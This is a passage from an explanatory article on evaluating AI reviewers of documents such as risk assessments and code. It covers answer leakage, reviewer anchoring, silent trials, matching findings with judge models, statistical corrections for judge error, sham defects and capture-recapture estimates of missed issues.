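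They then asked the model gpt-oss-120b to forecast using some of the pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer. The same model had judged which pages leaked the answer, so its misreadings may have affected both the sorting and the forecasts, but the gap is large.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences against leakage: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that screens the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites that publish the outcomes. Even so, filtering can miss some leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 audited search results stated a fact from after the permitted date, although all had passed the filter. If such results were spread evenly and a model read 50 search results per case,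 it would meet at least one leak in about half of the cases, though often not one that revealed the answer. For a trial on old cases, it is safer to turn search off and supply a saved, dated copy of whatever the model needs, such as the engineering standards in force at the time.

#### The case file

The file may contain the answer, for example if a reviewer wrote "valve undersized, see my email" in the margin or the archive holds the corrected version under the original name. Less obvious clues include tracked changes, a missing approval signature or a folder called "returned". A related problem is that some information in old records appears to have been available at the time of the decision but was not, as Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) warn in *STEP*, a description of software for testing medical AI on live cases.

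The testers should rebuild each file as it stood when the first reviewer opened it, and strip comments, revision history and hidden data. They can check for remaining clues by giving a model only the file names, dates and page counts and asking it for the verdicts. If it does clearly better than it would by always guessing the more common verdict, those details help predict the verdicts. Sometimes the reason is innocent (long assessments may really be worse), but the testers should find out what it is.

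### Keeping the model's output from the reviewers

If the reviewers see the model's output before they decide, their verdicts are no longer an independent standard. People who see a suggestion tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and even among very experienced ones it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and the first ten were all correct to build trust, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

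*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how a model's score changes when the human labellers have seen its suggestions. In an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some labelled the themes in conversation excerpts without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 and often adopted them. The models' measured performance rose significantly when the assisted labels were used as the reference standard. The workers were not experts and many of the labels were matters of opinion, so the suggestions probably influenced them more than they would influence an expert answering a question about valve size.

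In the invented trial, the model and the reviewers disagreed on 5 of 25 assessments. If the reviewers had seen the model's verdicts and changed three of their own to match, agreement would have risen from 80% to 92% without any improvement in the model.

Raters should not know the source of the output either. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* coded the models' answers as AI1 to AI5 and reshuffled the codes for every question, so that a rater who came to prefer "AI3" on one question could not carry that preference over to the next. When the comparison includes people, testers should also put all findings into one format, because raters can easily tell a model's tidy paragraphs from an engineer's abbreviations.

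### Silent trials

A silent trial prevents anchoring and most leakage. The frozen model reviews live cases as they arrive, and the testers store its output where the people deciding those cases cannot see it. The model cannot remember or look up the outcomes because the cases have not been decided yet. The model should run as soon as each file comes in, before reviewers add comments to it.

Medicine has the most experience with silent trials, mainly of predictive and image models. A 2026 scoping review in *Nature Health* by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues covered 75 evaluations in 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found large differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others gave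 no details of how the model performed in the clinic. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed.

A trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London is an example, again with a predictive model rather than a language model. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, trained to predict whether a child would stay in hospital for up to three days or for longer. The model was right 88% of the time on held-out old records, and 77.6% of the time when the hospital ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024. The paper calls this consistent with the earlier tests, which seems generous, since the error rate nearly doubled from 12% to 22%.

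The drop can be much larger, and sometimes the cause is mundane. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants, also not a language model. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one, fell from 0.90 on old data to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

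A silent trial also works for written reviews. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing the hidden text with a reference standard or scoring it against a rubric, and checking for unsupported statements and important omissions. It also notes that a silent trial can't show whether people make better decisions once they use the output.

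The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. If 10% of assessments are faulty, the engineering firm would have to wait for about 100 assessments to get 10 faulty ones, and longer if it wanted to see later events. Bramley and colleagues used old confirmed cancers because their silent period was too short to follow patients up. A sensible compromise is to test on old cases first, and run a silent trial only if the model does well enough to justify the wait.

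### Running each case more than once

A language model can give different answers to the same input. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found such variation in models' answers to identical queries about cancer treatment. If testers run each case only once, they therefore can't tell how much of the result is due to the model's ability and how much is due to luck.

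Suppose the engineering firm runs its model five times on each of the 25 assessments. Of the 10 faulty ones, the model flags six in all five runs, two in four runs, one in two runs and one never. Of the 15 sound ones, it flags one in all five runs, two in three runs, four in one run and eight never. The result depends on how the firm combines the runs.

| Scoring rule | Faulty assessments flagged (of 10) | Sound assessments flagged (of 15) |
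|---|---|---|
| Average of single runs | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged in most runs | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged in every run | 6 | 1 |
| Flagged in at least one run | 9 | 7 |

The firm should score the model the way it will use it. If the model will review each assessment once, the fair figure is the average of single runs. If the firm will pay for five runs and act on anything flagged in any of them, it should use the last row, including the seven false alarms. Quoting the 9 from that row beside the 3 from the first would be misleading, because no single way of using the model gives both figures.

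The number of cases whose verdict changed between runs is also worth reporting. Here it was 9 of 25, and the firm could send those to a person. That would not catch the faulty assessment that the model passed all five times. Repeats also do not make up for a shortage of cases, since 125 runs still cover only 25 assessments.

Testers need a second version of each case to find out whether the model depends on irrelevant wording, because repeating identical input doesn't reveal this. The second version should have the same facts and correct verdict, but with the sections in another order, different names or rephrased sentences. If the model's verdict changes between versions, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Testers should count each version as a separate run and report the share of cases in which the verdict changed.

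The tone of a file can matter as well as its wording. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases, three times each, and found that accuracy fell markedly when a simulated patient described the case in a biased way. An emphatic claim in a risk assessment's cover letter that the valve sizing is fine could have a similar effect. The firm could test this by adding such a letter to some of the sound cases and some of the faulty ones.

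### Reporting every case

Some runs will time out, break off halfway or return something unreadable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a test of nine models on 470 forecasting questions, left failed calls and malformed answers out of its analysis. That may be reasonable for research on what models know, but a firm buying reviews has to deal with the unreviewed assessments. If the invented model's two misses had been runs that returned nothing, dropping them would have raised its hit rate from 80% to 100%. The testers should report how many cases were eligible, how many they drew, how many runs failed and how they scored the failures.

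Medical researchers have checklists for such reports, and most of the items make sense for contracts or code too. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is the closest match for a trial of verdicts because it covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, researchers who follow it should report where the data came from, how people labelled it, how the researchers processed it and how the system performed on outside data. TRIPOD+AI is a similar checklist for models that predict an outcome, and TRIPOD-LLM adapts it to language models, with some items that depend on the task.

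The DECIDE-AI checklist applies once people start using an AI system's output in early clinical trials. It mainly covers the setting, the users, the workflow, how people and the AI system interact, and any safety problems, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. For larger trials of an AI system's effects, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist, including the algorithm's version, the handling of input data and an analysis of errors, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains. A trial can meet any of these checklists and still use badly chosen cases, but readers will at least be able to see how the testers chose them.

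## Matching the model's findings to the reviewers' findings

The model in the invented trial found 39 of the 60 logged issues, but that count depends on what the testers accepted as the same issue. Two engineers rarely describe a fault in the same words, and two comments about one valve may concern different faults. The matching rule can more than double a hit rate. Kim and colleagues found that a single AI reviewer of the *Nature*-family papers commented on the same part of the paper for 64.2% of a human reviewer's points, but made the same criticism for only 27.1%.

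### Deciding whether two findings match

Testers start by splitting every review into single points. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) defines a point as one problem that needs one fix, and leaves out praise and neutral remarks. By this definition, "the relief valve is too small and nobody has tested the alarm" is two points. Testers need to split the reviewers' log and the model's output in the same way, because the point counts are the denominators of the hit rate and the precision.

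The testers then compare the model's points with the reviewers' points. Kim and colleagues divide each point into its target (the part of the document it is about), its criticism (what is wrong there) and its evidence. Two points match if they share a target and a criticism, even if their evidence differs.

Suppose an engineer logged "The relief valve is too small for a fire" and the model reported "The file contains no test record for the relief valve". This is a hit under a loose rule that requires only that both findings concern the same item, but a miss under a strict rule that also requires them to make the same criticism. The strict rule is better here because an engineer who acted on the model's finding would have the valve tested but would not replace it with a larger one.

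Requiring the same evidence as well would usually be too strict. One engineer might use a calculation to show that the valve is too small, and another might use the manufacturer's data sheet, but both would have found the fault. The testers still need to check the model's evidence, but separately from whether the points match.

The loose rule is reasonable if engineers use the model only to decide where to look. Suppose that, for 9 of the 21 issues it missed, the model criticised the right component for the wrong reason. Its hit rate would be 80% (48/60) under the loose rule, against 65% under the strict rule. The firm could publish both figures, as long as it labels the 80% "right component" and not "issue found".

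Matching should be one-to-one, with each finding matching at most one issue. Otherwise, a model could raise its hit rate by being vague. For example, "The overpressure protection is inadequate" might cover the valve, the alarm and a missing pressure gauge, but it names none of them, so it deserves a partial match at best. A finding that names all three faults should already have become three points at the splitting stage. If the model reports the same issue three times, the testers should count one hit and record the repeats separately, because they are neither new issues nor false alarms.

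The order of matching can also change the number of hits. Suppose finding A fits issues 1 and 2, but finding B fits only issue 1. Pairing A with issue 1 leaves B unmatched and gives one hit, while pairing A with issue 2 leaves issue 1 free for B and gives two. Testers should choose the pairing that produces the most matches, so the result doesn't depend on which finding they read first.

### Judge models as matchers

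People can do all of this by hand in a small trial. With 60 issues and 100 findings spread evenly over 25 assessments, they would have only 240 pairs to read. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs, so they used a judge model.

Measures of textual similarity are cheaper than judge models but less accurate. In an example from *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both warned that a function could crash on malformed input. The two comments scored 7 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, and 55 on a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent a text's meaning. On 164 pairs with human labels, Kim and colleagues found that two embedding models were right 77.4% and 80.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% to 92.7% for six judge models.

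They chose GPT-5.4 as their judge. It identified 61 of the 70 true matches, a sensitivity of 87%, and rejected 91 of the 94 non-matches, a specificity of 97%. It was more likely to miss a true match than to accept a false one. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in judges that assess whether a model's output is correct, which accept most correct outputs but also too many incorrect ones. Testers can't assume which kind of error a judge will tend to make, so they have to measure this on their own matching task.

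A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show the direction of its errors either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on classifying answers as accurate or not. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, yet on the near-agreement items some judges made only false positives and others only false negatives. Longer and more detailed prompts nearly always made the judges stricter. A judge's strictness matters a great deal for a hit rate, as the gap between Zhang and Abernethy's two judges showed.

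Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, shows how far a matcher can distort a rate. The study checked whether the products that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. On one set of toys, a common fuzzy-matching rule matched 93.8% of the recommendations to the catalogue, while a human annotator matched 48.9%. F1 was a poor guide to which matcher to trust, since a rule that marked every title as present still scored 0.782.

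Ravikumar instead chose the matcher whose overall rate was closest to the annotator's. This judge model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives on 201 items, so its rate was 4 percentage points too low. Choosing by net error makes sense for estimating a hit rate, because opposite errors cancel out, but less sense if the firm also wants to know which issues the model missed, since 24 of the 201 decisions were wrong.

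Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote is of limited help, because the repeated votes are strongly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models, where 1 means the votes are always identical. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its decisions when the testers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. Randomising the order of the two findings is therefore a simple precaution.

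Judges that give different overlap rates can still agree on which of two groups has the higher rate. Gusev had four models each extract and match the points in 510 sets of reviews. Their measurements of the overlap between reviewers ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, but all four showed a rise between two years of the same conference. Gusev checked the main matcher against a majority of the other three models, without human labels for the matches, so all four could share some errors.

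### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the hit rate. Suppose the firm asks a judge model whether each of the 60 logged issues appears in the invented model's output, and the judge credits 36 (60%). Its sensitivity is 0.90, so it recognises 90% of the issues that the model really found. Its specificity is 0.95, so it wrongly credits 5% of those that the model missed. The apparent rate combines the two:

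apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true rate = (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.85 ≈ 0.65

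This comes to about 39 issues, the number the testers counted by hand. The correction applies only to the total and does not show which issues the judge got wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to judge models and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. With this judge, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above. A model that had found 10% of the issues, for example, would appear to have found 13.5%. The judge would therefore make the gap between a weak and a strong model look smaller than it is.

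The judge's error rates must be measured on the same kind of decision as the apparent hit rate. Kim and colleagues measured their judge on pairs of findings, but a hit rate counts issues, and the judge may compare each issue with many findings. If its errors were independent, a judge with a specificity of 97% per pair would wrongly count a missed issue as found about 11% of the time with 4 findings per case, and 46% of the time with 20. Testers should measure the error rates per issue, on reviews of about the same length as those in the trial.

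The correction also adds uncertainty, because the testers only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the firm estimated them from 80 other issues that people had matched by hand, 40 found and 40 missed. Lee and colleagues' variance formula would then give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 81% around the corrected 65%. The interval around the raw 60%, which ignores the judge's errors, would be about 48% to 72%.

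The labour that went into those 80 issues would have been enough to match all 60 in the firm's trial by hand. Lee and colleagues study this trade-off for much larger trials, in which machine scoring is almost free. Even with unlimited machine-scored cases, a judge that is equally good at accepting and rejecting must be right at least 85% of the time to beat direct human labelling on the same budget. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

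#### Prediction-powered inference

In an alternative method, prediction-powered inference, people match a random sample of the trial's own issues, and the testers adjust the judge's overall rate by the average difference between the people's decisions and the judge's on that sample. If the judge credits 60% of all issues, but 5 percentage points fewer than people do on the sample, the estimate is 65%. This method doesn't use the judge's sensitivity or specificity. A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when its decisions predict the human ones poorly.

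Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge. In their simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. They also compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be of much use.

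Lee and colleagues show one advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when true matches are more common in the labelled set than in the trial, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same advantage over its own calibration method. When the labelled set contained 30% or 70% positives and the test set about 51%, that method was off by 14 percentage points, while the average error of Rogan-Gladen stayed below one point.

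The choice between PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen therefore depends on where the labels come from. If people have matched a random sample of the issues in the current trial, PPI++ is better. If the labels come from an older trial, or from a set with extra matches added on purpose, Rogan-Gladen is safer, as long as the judge is good.

#### When the correction fails

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0.85 for the invented judge. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, J would be 0.2, and a one-point error in the apparent rate, measured in percentage points, would become a five-point error in the corrected rate.

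Comparing two models is riskier still. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and shared error rates, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's), so one set of error rates could not be accurate for both. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

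Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. J can also differ between a model and human reviewers, because the judge may handle an engineer's terse notes differently from a model's full sentences. Kim and colleagues had no pairs of human findings among their 164 labelled pairs, so they had to assume that the judge's error rates also applied to such pairs.

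The corrected rate can also fall below zero when the judge credits few issues. If it credited only 2 of the 60, the formula would give a true rate of −2%, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly credit about 3 of 60 even if the model had found none. When Ravikumar corrected the rates at which four models recommended films that were not in the catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative, and Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. The specificity estimate was based on only three hand-labelled films that were truly missing, so it could only have been 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Kim and colleagues round negative rates up to zero, which makes the values possible but adds no information.

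### Sham defects

Testers can look for false credit without labelling any real matches by adding made-up issues to the list that the judge checks. If the judge credits the model with finding one of these issues, the credit is probably an error.

In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) used this method in November to compare several ways of having language models review software designs. A model planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. For each review, three judge models from different families received a list of the planted defects and six sham defects in random order. They were not told which defects were shams or which set-up had produced the review. A defect counted as found if all three judges matched it to a finding in the first screening, or if two confirmed the match in a fresh session.

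To measure sensitivity, a model from a fourth family wrote findings that did describe the planted defects, some standing alone and some buried among other findings. The judges recognised 3,362 of these 3,384 findings (99.3%) and credited 26 of 2,256 shams (1.2%). Farrag then corrected each hit rate with this formula:

corrected rate = (observed rate − sham rate) / (sensitivity − sham rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with the sham rate in place of 1 − specificity.

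The shams helped Farrag improve the judges' instructions during the study. Under the first wording, sham credits for one set-up exceeded his 5% limit on the first 12 documents. He clarified how closely a finding must match a defect, then finalized the new wording before scoring the other 35. The change affected one of the results. A five-stage review found fewer defects than a single reviewer under both wordings, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero only under the new one.

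Sham defects also showed how a longer report can inflate the hit rate. When Farrag added the intermediate reports from the five-stage review to the final report, the observed hit rate rose from 44.9% to 52.0%, but the number of sham defects credited as found also rose, from 11 to 24 out of 282. A rough correction that assumes 99% sensitivity reduces the gain from 7 percentage points to 5, so false matches may account for nearly a third of the gain.

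The strong control results may not carry over to real findings. A finding written to describe a known defect is probably easier to recognise than a reviewer's half-right remark, and Farrag had no independent human labels to check this. He gave two further models the 114 decisions on which the two wordings had produced different results, and the models' answers differed on 81 of them. A sham credit is also not always the judge's mistake, because the reviewer may have reported that non-existent fault.

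An engineering firm could use the method by adding a few issues from other vessels' assessments to each list. Someone would first have to make sure that those issues were absent from the assessment in question.

### Turning each concern into a test

For code, testers can use a program, rather than a judge, to decide whether two comments match. Zhang and colleagues did this in their benchmark, c-CRAB. They turned each human review comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The tool under evaluation reviews the original code, a coding agent revises the code using the tool's comments, and the test runs on the result. If the test passes, the tool gets credit for raising the human reviewer's concern.

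Of 1,313 comments, 595 described a specific problem that a test could verify, and 481 yielded a working test. The team then kept only the 234 whose tests the coding agent could pass when given the human comment. The human reviewers score 100% on the benchmark because of this selection, so their score does not measure how many problems people catch.

Zhang and colleagues tested four tools in a paper published in March 2026.

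| Tool | Comments made | Tests passed (of 234) | Tests passed that run the code (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

Together the tools passed 41.5% of the tests. Claude Code's lead comes from the 192 tests that inspect the text of the code without running it. On the 42 that run the code, it tied with two other tools. It also made four times as many comments as Codex, which gave it more chances to match a human reviewer's concern, and the score does not penalize useless comments. Claude Code was also the coding agent that made the revisions, so it may have worked better with its own comments than with other tools' comments.

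The tests can be strict. In one example, a programmer had limited some column names to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a TextField, a type of field for long text, while Claude Code warned about the limit and suggested raising it to 400. A judge model classified the two comments as the same concern, and they would probably match under Kim and colleagues' rule too. But the test looked for the word "TextField" in the code, so the revision based on Claude Code's comment failed. That is fair if the organisation plans to have an agent apply the comments automatically. A human programmer, however, might have read the warning and chosen a TextField anyway, so the pass rates may understate how many of the reviewers' concerns the tools noticed.

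A test can also fail to capture what the reviewer meant. Two of the researchers independently checked 50 tests against the original comments and agreed on 84% of them. The disagreements involved tests that covered only part of a comment or accepted only one way of fixing the problem. The result also depends on the coding agent, which may misunderstand a good comment or fix a problem the tool didn't report.

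Few contracts or risk assessments include anything a computer can run, but a firm can apply the same idea to some issues. For example, it could give an engineer only the model's finding, ask for a revised assessment, and then repeat the valve-sizing calculation to see whether the valve is now large enough.

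## Counting what the model missed

Testers can count a miss only if somebody has found the issue. The 21 misses in the invented trial are issues that the engineers logged and the model didn't report. If one of the vessels also had a cracked weld that neither the engineers nor the model noticed, the results wouldn't show it. A hit rate therefore describes performance against a particular list of issues, and the same model can have very different hit rates on different lists.

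GPT-5.4, for example, found 26.6% of the issues on the benchmark that Kim and colleagues derived from scientists' ratings of real criticisms. The same model caught 60 of the 100 errors that Litvak (2026) planted in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, or 56 with high reasoning effort. The two tests also used different papers, prompts and scoring, so the different lists of issues don't explain the whole gap. Neither figure can be taken as GPT-5.4's hit rate on scientific papers in general.

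Testers can take the list of issues from the reviewers' log, pool everyone's confirmed findings, estimate how many issues nobody found, or plant errors themselves. The invented firm planted no errors, but it can calculate hit rates using the other three methods.

| List | Issues | Model's hit rate | People's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' log | 60 | 39/60 = 65% | 60/60 = 100% |
| Pool of confirmed findings | 90 | 69/90 = 77% | 60/90 = 67% |
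| Estimated total | about 106 | 69/106 = 65% | 60/106 = 57% |

### The log and the pool

The log can't be used to compare the model with the people who wrote it, because their own hit rate is 100% by definition. Scoring against the log also gives the model no credit for the 30 real issues they missed.

The pool fixes both problems by adding those 30 issues to the 60 in the log. The model now has a higher hit rate than the people, provided the adjudicators were right about the 30. The adjudicators should also check the log as strictly as they check the model's findings. The firm took all 60 logged issues as real, but if 6 of them were mistakes that the model had rightly not reported, the pool would shrink to 84, the model's hit rate would rise to 82% (69/84) and the people's would fall to 64% (54/84).

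An incomplete pool of issues inflates the hit rate of everyone who contributed to it, because the pool includes all of their own real findings but the denominator leaves out any issues that nobody found.

A reviewer tested after the pool is built can score too low, because real issues it finds outside the pool are not counted. Suppose the firm tests a second model, which finds 66 of the 90 pooled issues and 12 real ones that are not in the pool. It scores 73% against the old pool, below the first model's 77%. If the firm adds the 12 new issues, the second model scores 76% (78/102) and the first drops to 68% (69/102). The firm should therefore recalculate every score whenever the pool grows, and never compare scores from different pools.

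### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count in full. Suppose a biologist catches 60 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 69 fish and finds marks on 39 of them, or 57%. If marked fish are as easy to catch as the others, the 60 marked fish should be about 57% of all the fish in the pond, for a total of about 106.

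The same calculation works for faults in a document. The people's log takes the place of the first catch and the model's real findings take the place of the second:

estimated total = people's issues × model's issues / issues found by both

60 × 69 / 39 ≈ 106

The people and the model found 90 different issues between them, so by this estimate both missed about 16. According to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for two proofreaders. If one finds a share *p* of the errors and the other independently finds a share *q*, both will find a share *p* × *q*, and the unknown shares cancel out of the formula.

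*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) explains that the number of defects can't be separated from the inspector's skill using one inspector's counts. A short list could come from a good document or a careless reader, so at least two reviewers are necessary.

The model's estimated hit rate of 65% is the same as its hit rate against the log because the formula treats the engineers' log as a fair sample of all the issues. Likewise, the engineers' estimated hit rate is the share of the model's real findings that they had logged (39/69, or 57%). If the formula's assumptions hold, the log gives a better estimate of the model's true hit rate than the pool does.

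The estimate of 106 is also subject to chance. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, named after Chapman, and gives its variance:

estimated total = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

variance = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)(*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of issues on the two lists, and *m* is the number on both. For the invented trial, the corrected total is still about 106, with a 95% confidence interval of about 93 to 118. The number of issues that everyone missed could therefore be from 3 to 28, even if all the assumptions are true.

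The interval is much wider when reviewers find few of the same issues. If two reviewers each find 20 issues and share 4, the simple formula estimates a total of 100. One more shared issue would lower the estimate to 80, and one fewer would raise it to 133.

#### When the assumptions fail

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the classic capture-recapture method. The method assumes that the population stays the same between the two catches, every member is equally likely to be caught, the catches are independent, and nobody confuses one member with another.

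A document trial can easily meet the assumption of a constant population by giving everyone the same version of each file. The other three assumptions are harder to meet.

Some real issues are harder to find than others. Suppose a set of contracts has 50 obvious issues and 50 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of the obvious issues and 30% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer reports 60 issues. About 45 of these are the same, nearly all of them obvious, so the formula gives a total of 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so the formula implies that they missed only 5, but they actually missed 25. The estimate is too low even though neither reviewer influenced the other.

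Shared blind spots have the same effect. Suppose the firm's 25 assessments contain another 30 faults that can be found only by checking an old drawing, which neither the engineers nor the model opened. None of the three numbers in the formula would change, so it would still give 106 faults when there were actually 136. The model's real hit rate would be 51%.

The overlap can also be too small, which makes the estimate too high. This would happen if the engineers concentrated on the hardware and the model on the paperwork. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found some similar division of labour in reviews of 70 machine-learning papers. On average, human reviewers and three AI systems both commented on 7 paragraphs per paper, only the humans commented on another 9, and only the AI systems commented on another 15. The humans wrote 39% of all comments but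 80% of those about novelty and other matters concerning the whole paper.

Matching mistakes also distort the estimate. If the testers in the invented trial had overlooked 4 of the 39 matches, they would have counted those issues twice in the pool, and the estimated total would have risen from 106 to 118. False alarms that adjudicators accept as real also push the estimate up. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare such errors to the "ghost" animals that genotyping mistakes create in wildlife surveys. Nobody catches a ghost a second time, so it adds to one list but not to the overlap.

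#### What software inspectors learned

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions on the requirements or designs of new features. Takamatsu and colleagues note that nobody knew the true number of defects in that material, so nobody could check how accurate the estimates were. Briand and colleagues later compared estimators on four requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, using data from experiments with 12 and 13 professionals.

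Inspectors mainly wanted to know whether they could stop looking. The larger the share of defects that appear on only one person's list, the more defects probably remain. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, describe the number of inspectors as the main problem with this way of estimating, because a suitable estimate requires at least four. The invented trial has only two lists.

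*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) identifies dependence between the lists as what makes the method fail in software inspection, and notes that the classic estimates are too low when some issues are easier to detect than others. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between pairs of lists. They still have to make an assumption about the issues missing from every list, and they can't use the data to test it.

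Running the same model four times would not provide four useful lists. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the psychology papers three times, and the repeats caught no additional errors. The lists would overlap so heavily that the formula would estimate almost no missed issues, even if the model had missed 40 of the 100. Separate logs from engineers who worked alone, plus findings from models made by different companies, would work better. Even then, I would read the result as a warning that issues remain rather than as a count of them, so the firm should publish the 77% and the 65% together and explain the difference.

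### Planted errors

Planted errors avoid this guesswork, and researchers have used them to test human peer reviewers as well as models. Testers can make the hit rate almost as high or low as they like by choosing which errors to plant, so its meaning depends on how they chose them.

To build the benchmark *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (November 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of papers accepted at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. For each claim, the model then rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it.

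Xi and colleagues then filtered the errors. The model that had written an error judged whether it was too easy, and a fresh copy of that model then tried to find it in the altered paper. The researchers threw out every error that the copy found. Only 632 (7%) of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote survived the filters. After discarding files that would not compile and keeping one error per paper from each model, they had 713 altered papers.

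The researchers tested five models and allowed each to name up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT-5 had the highest hit rate at 39.1%, followed by DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 at 35.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest at 19.8%. A leading model had already missed all of these errors once, so these rates are weak evidence of how many ordinary errors the same models would have caught in 2025.

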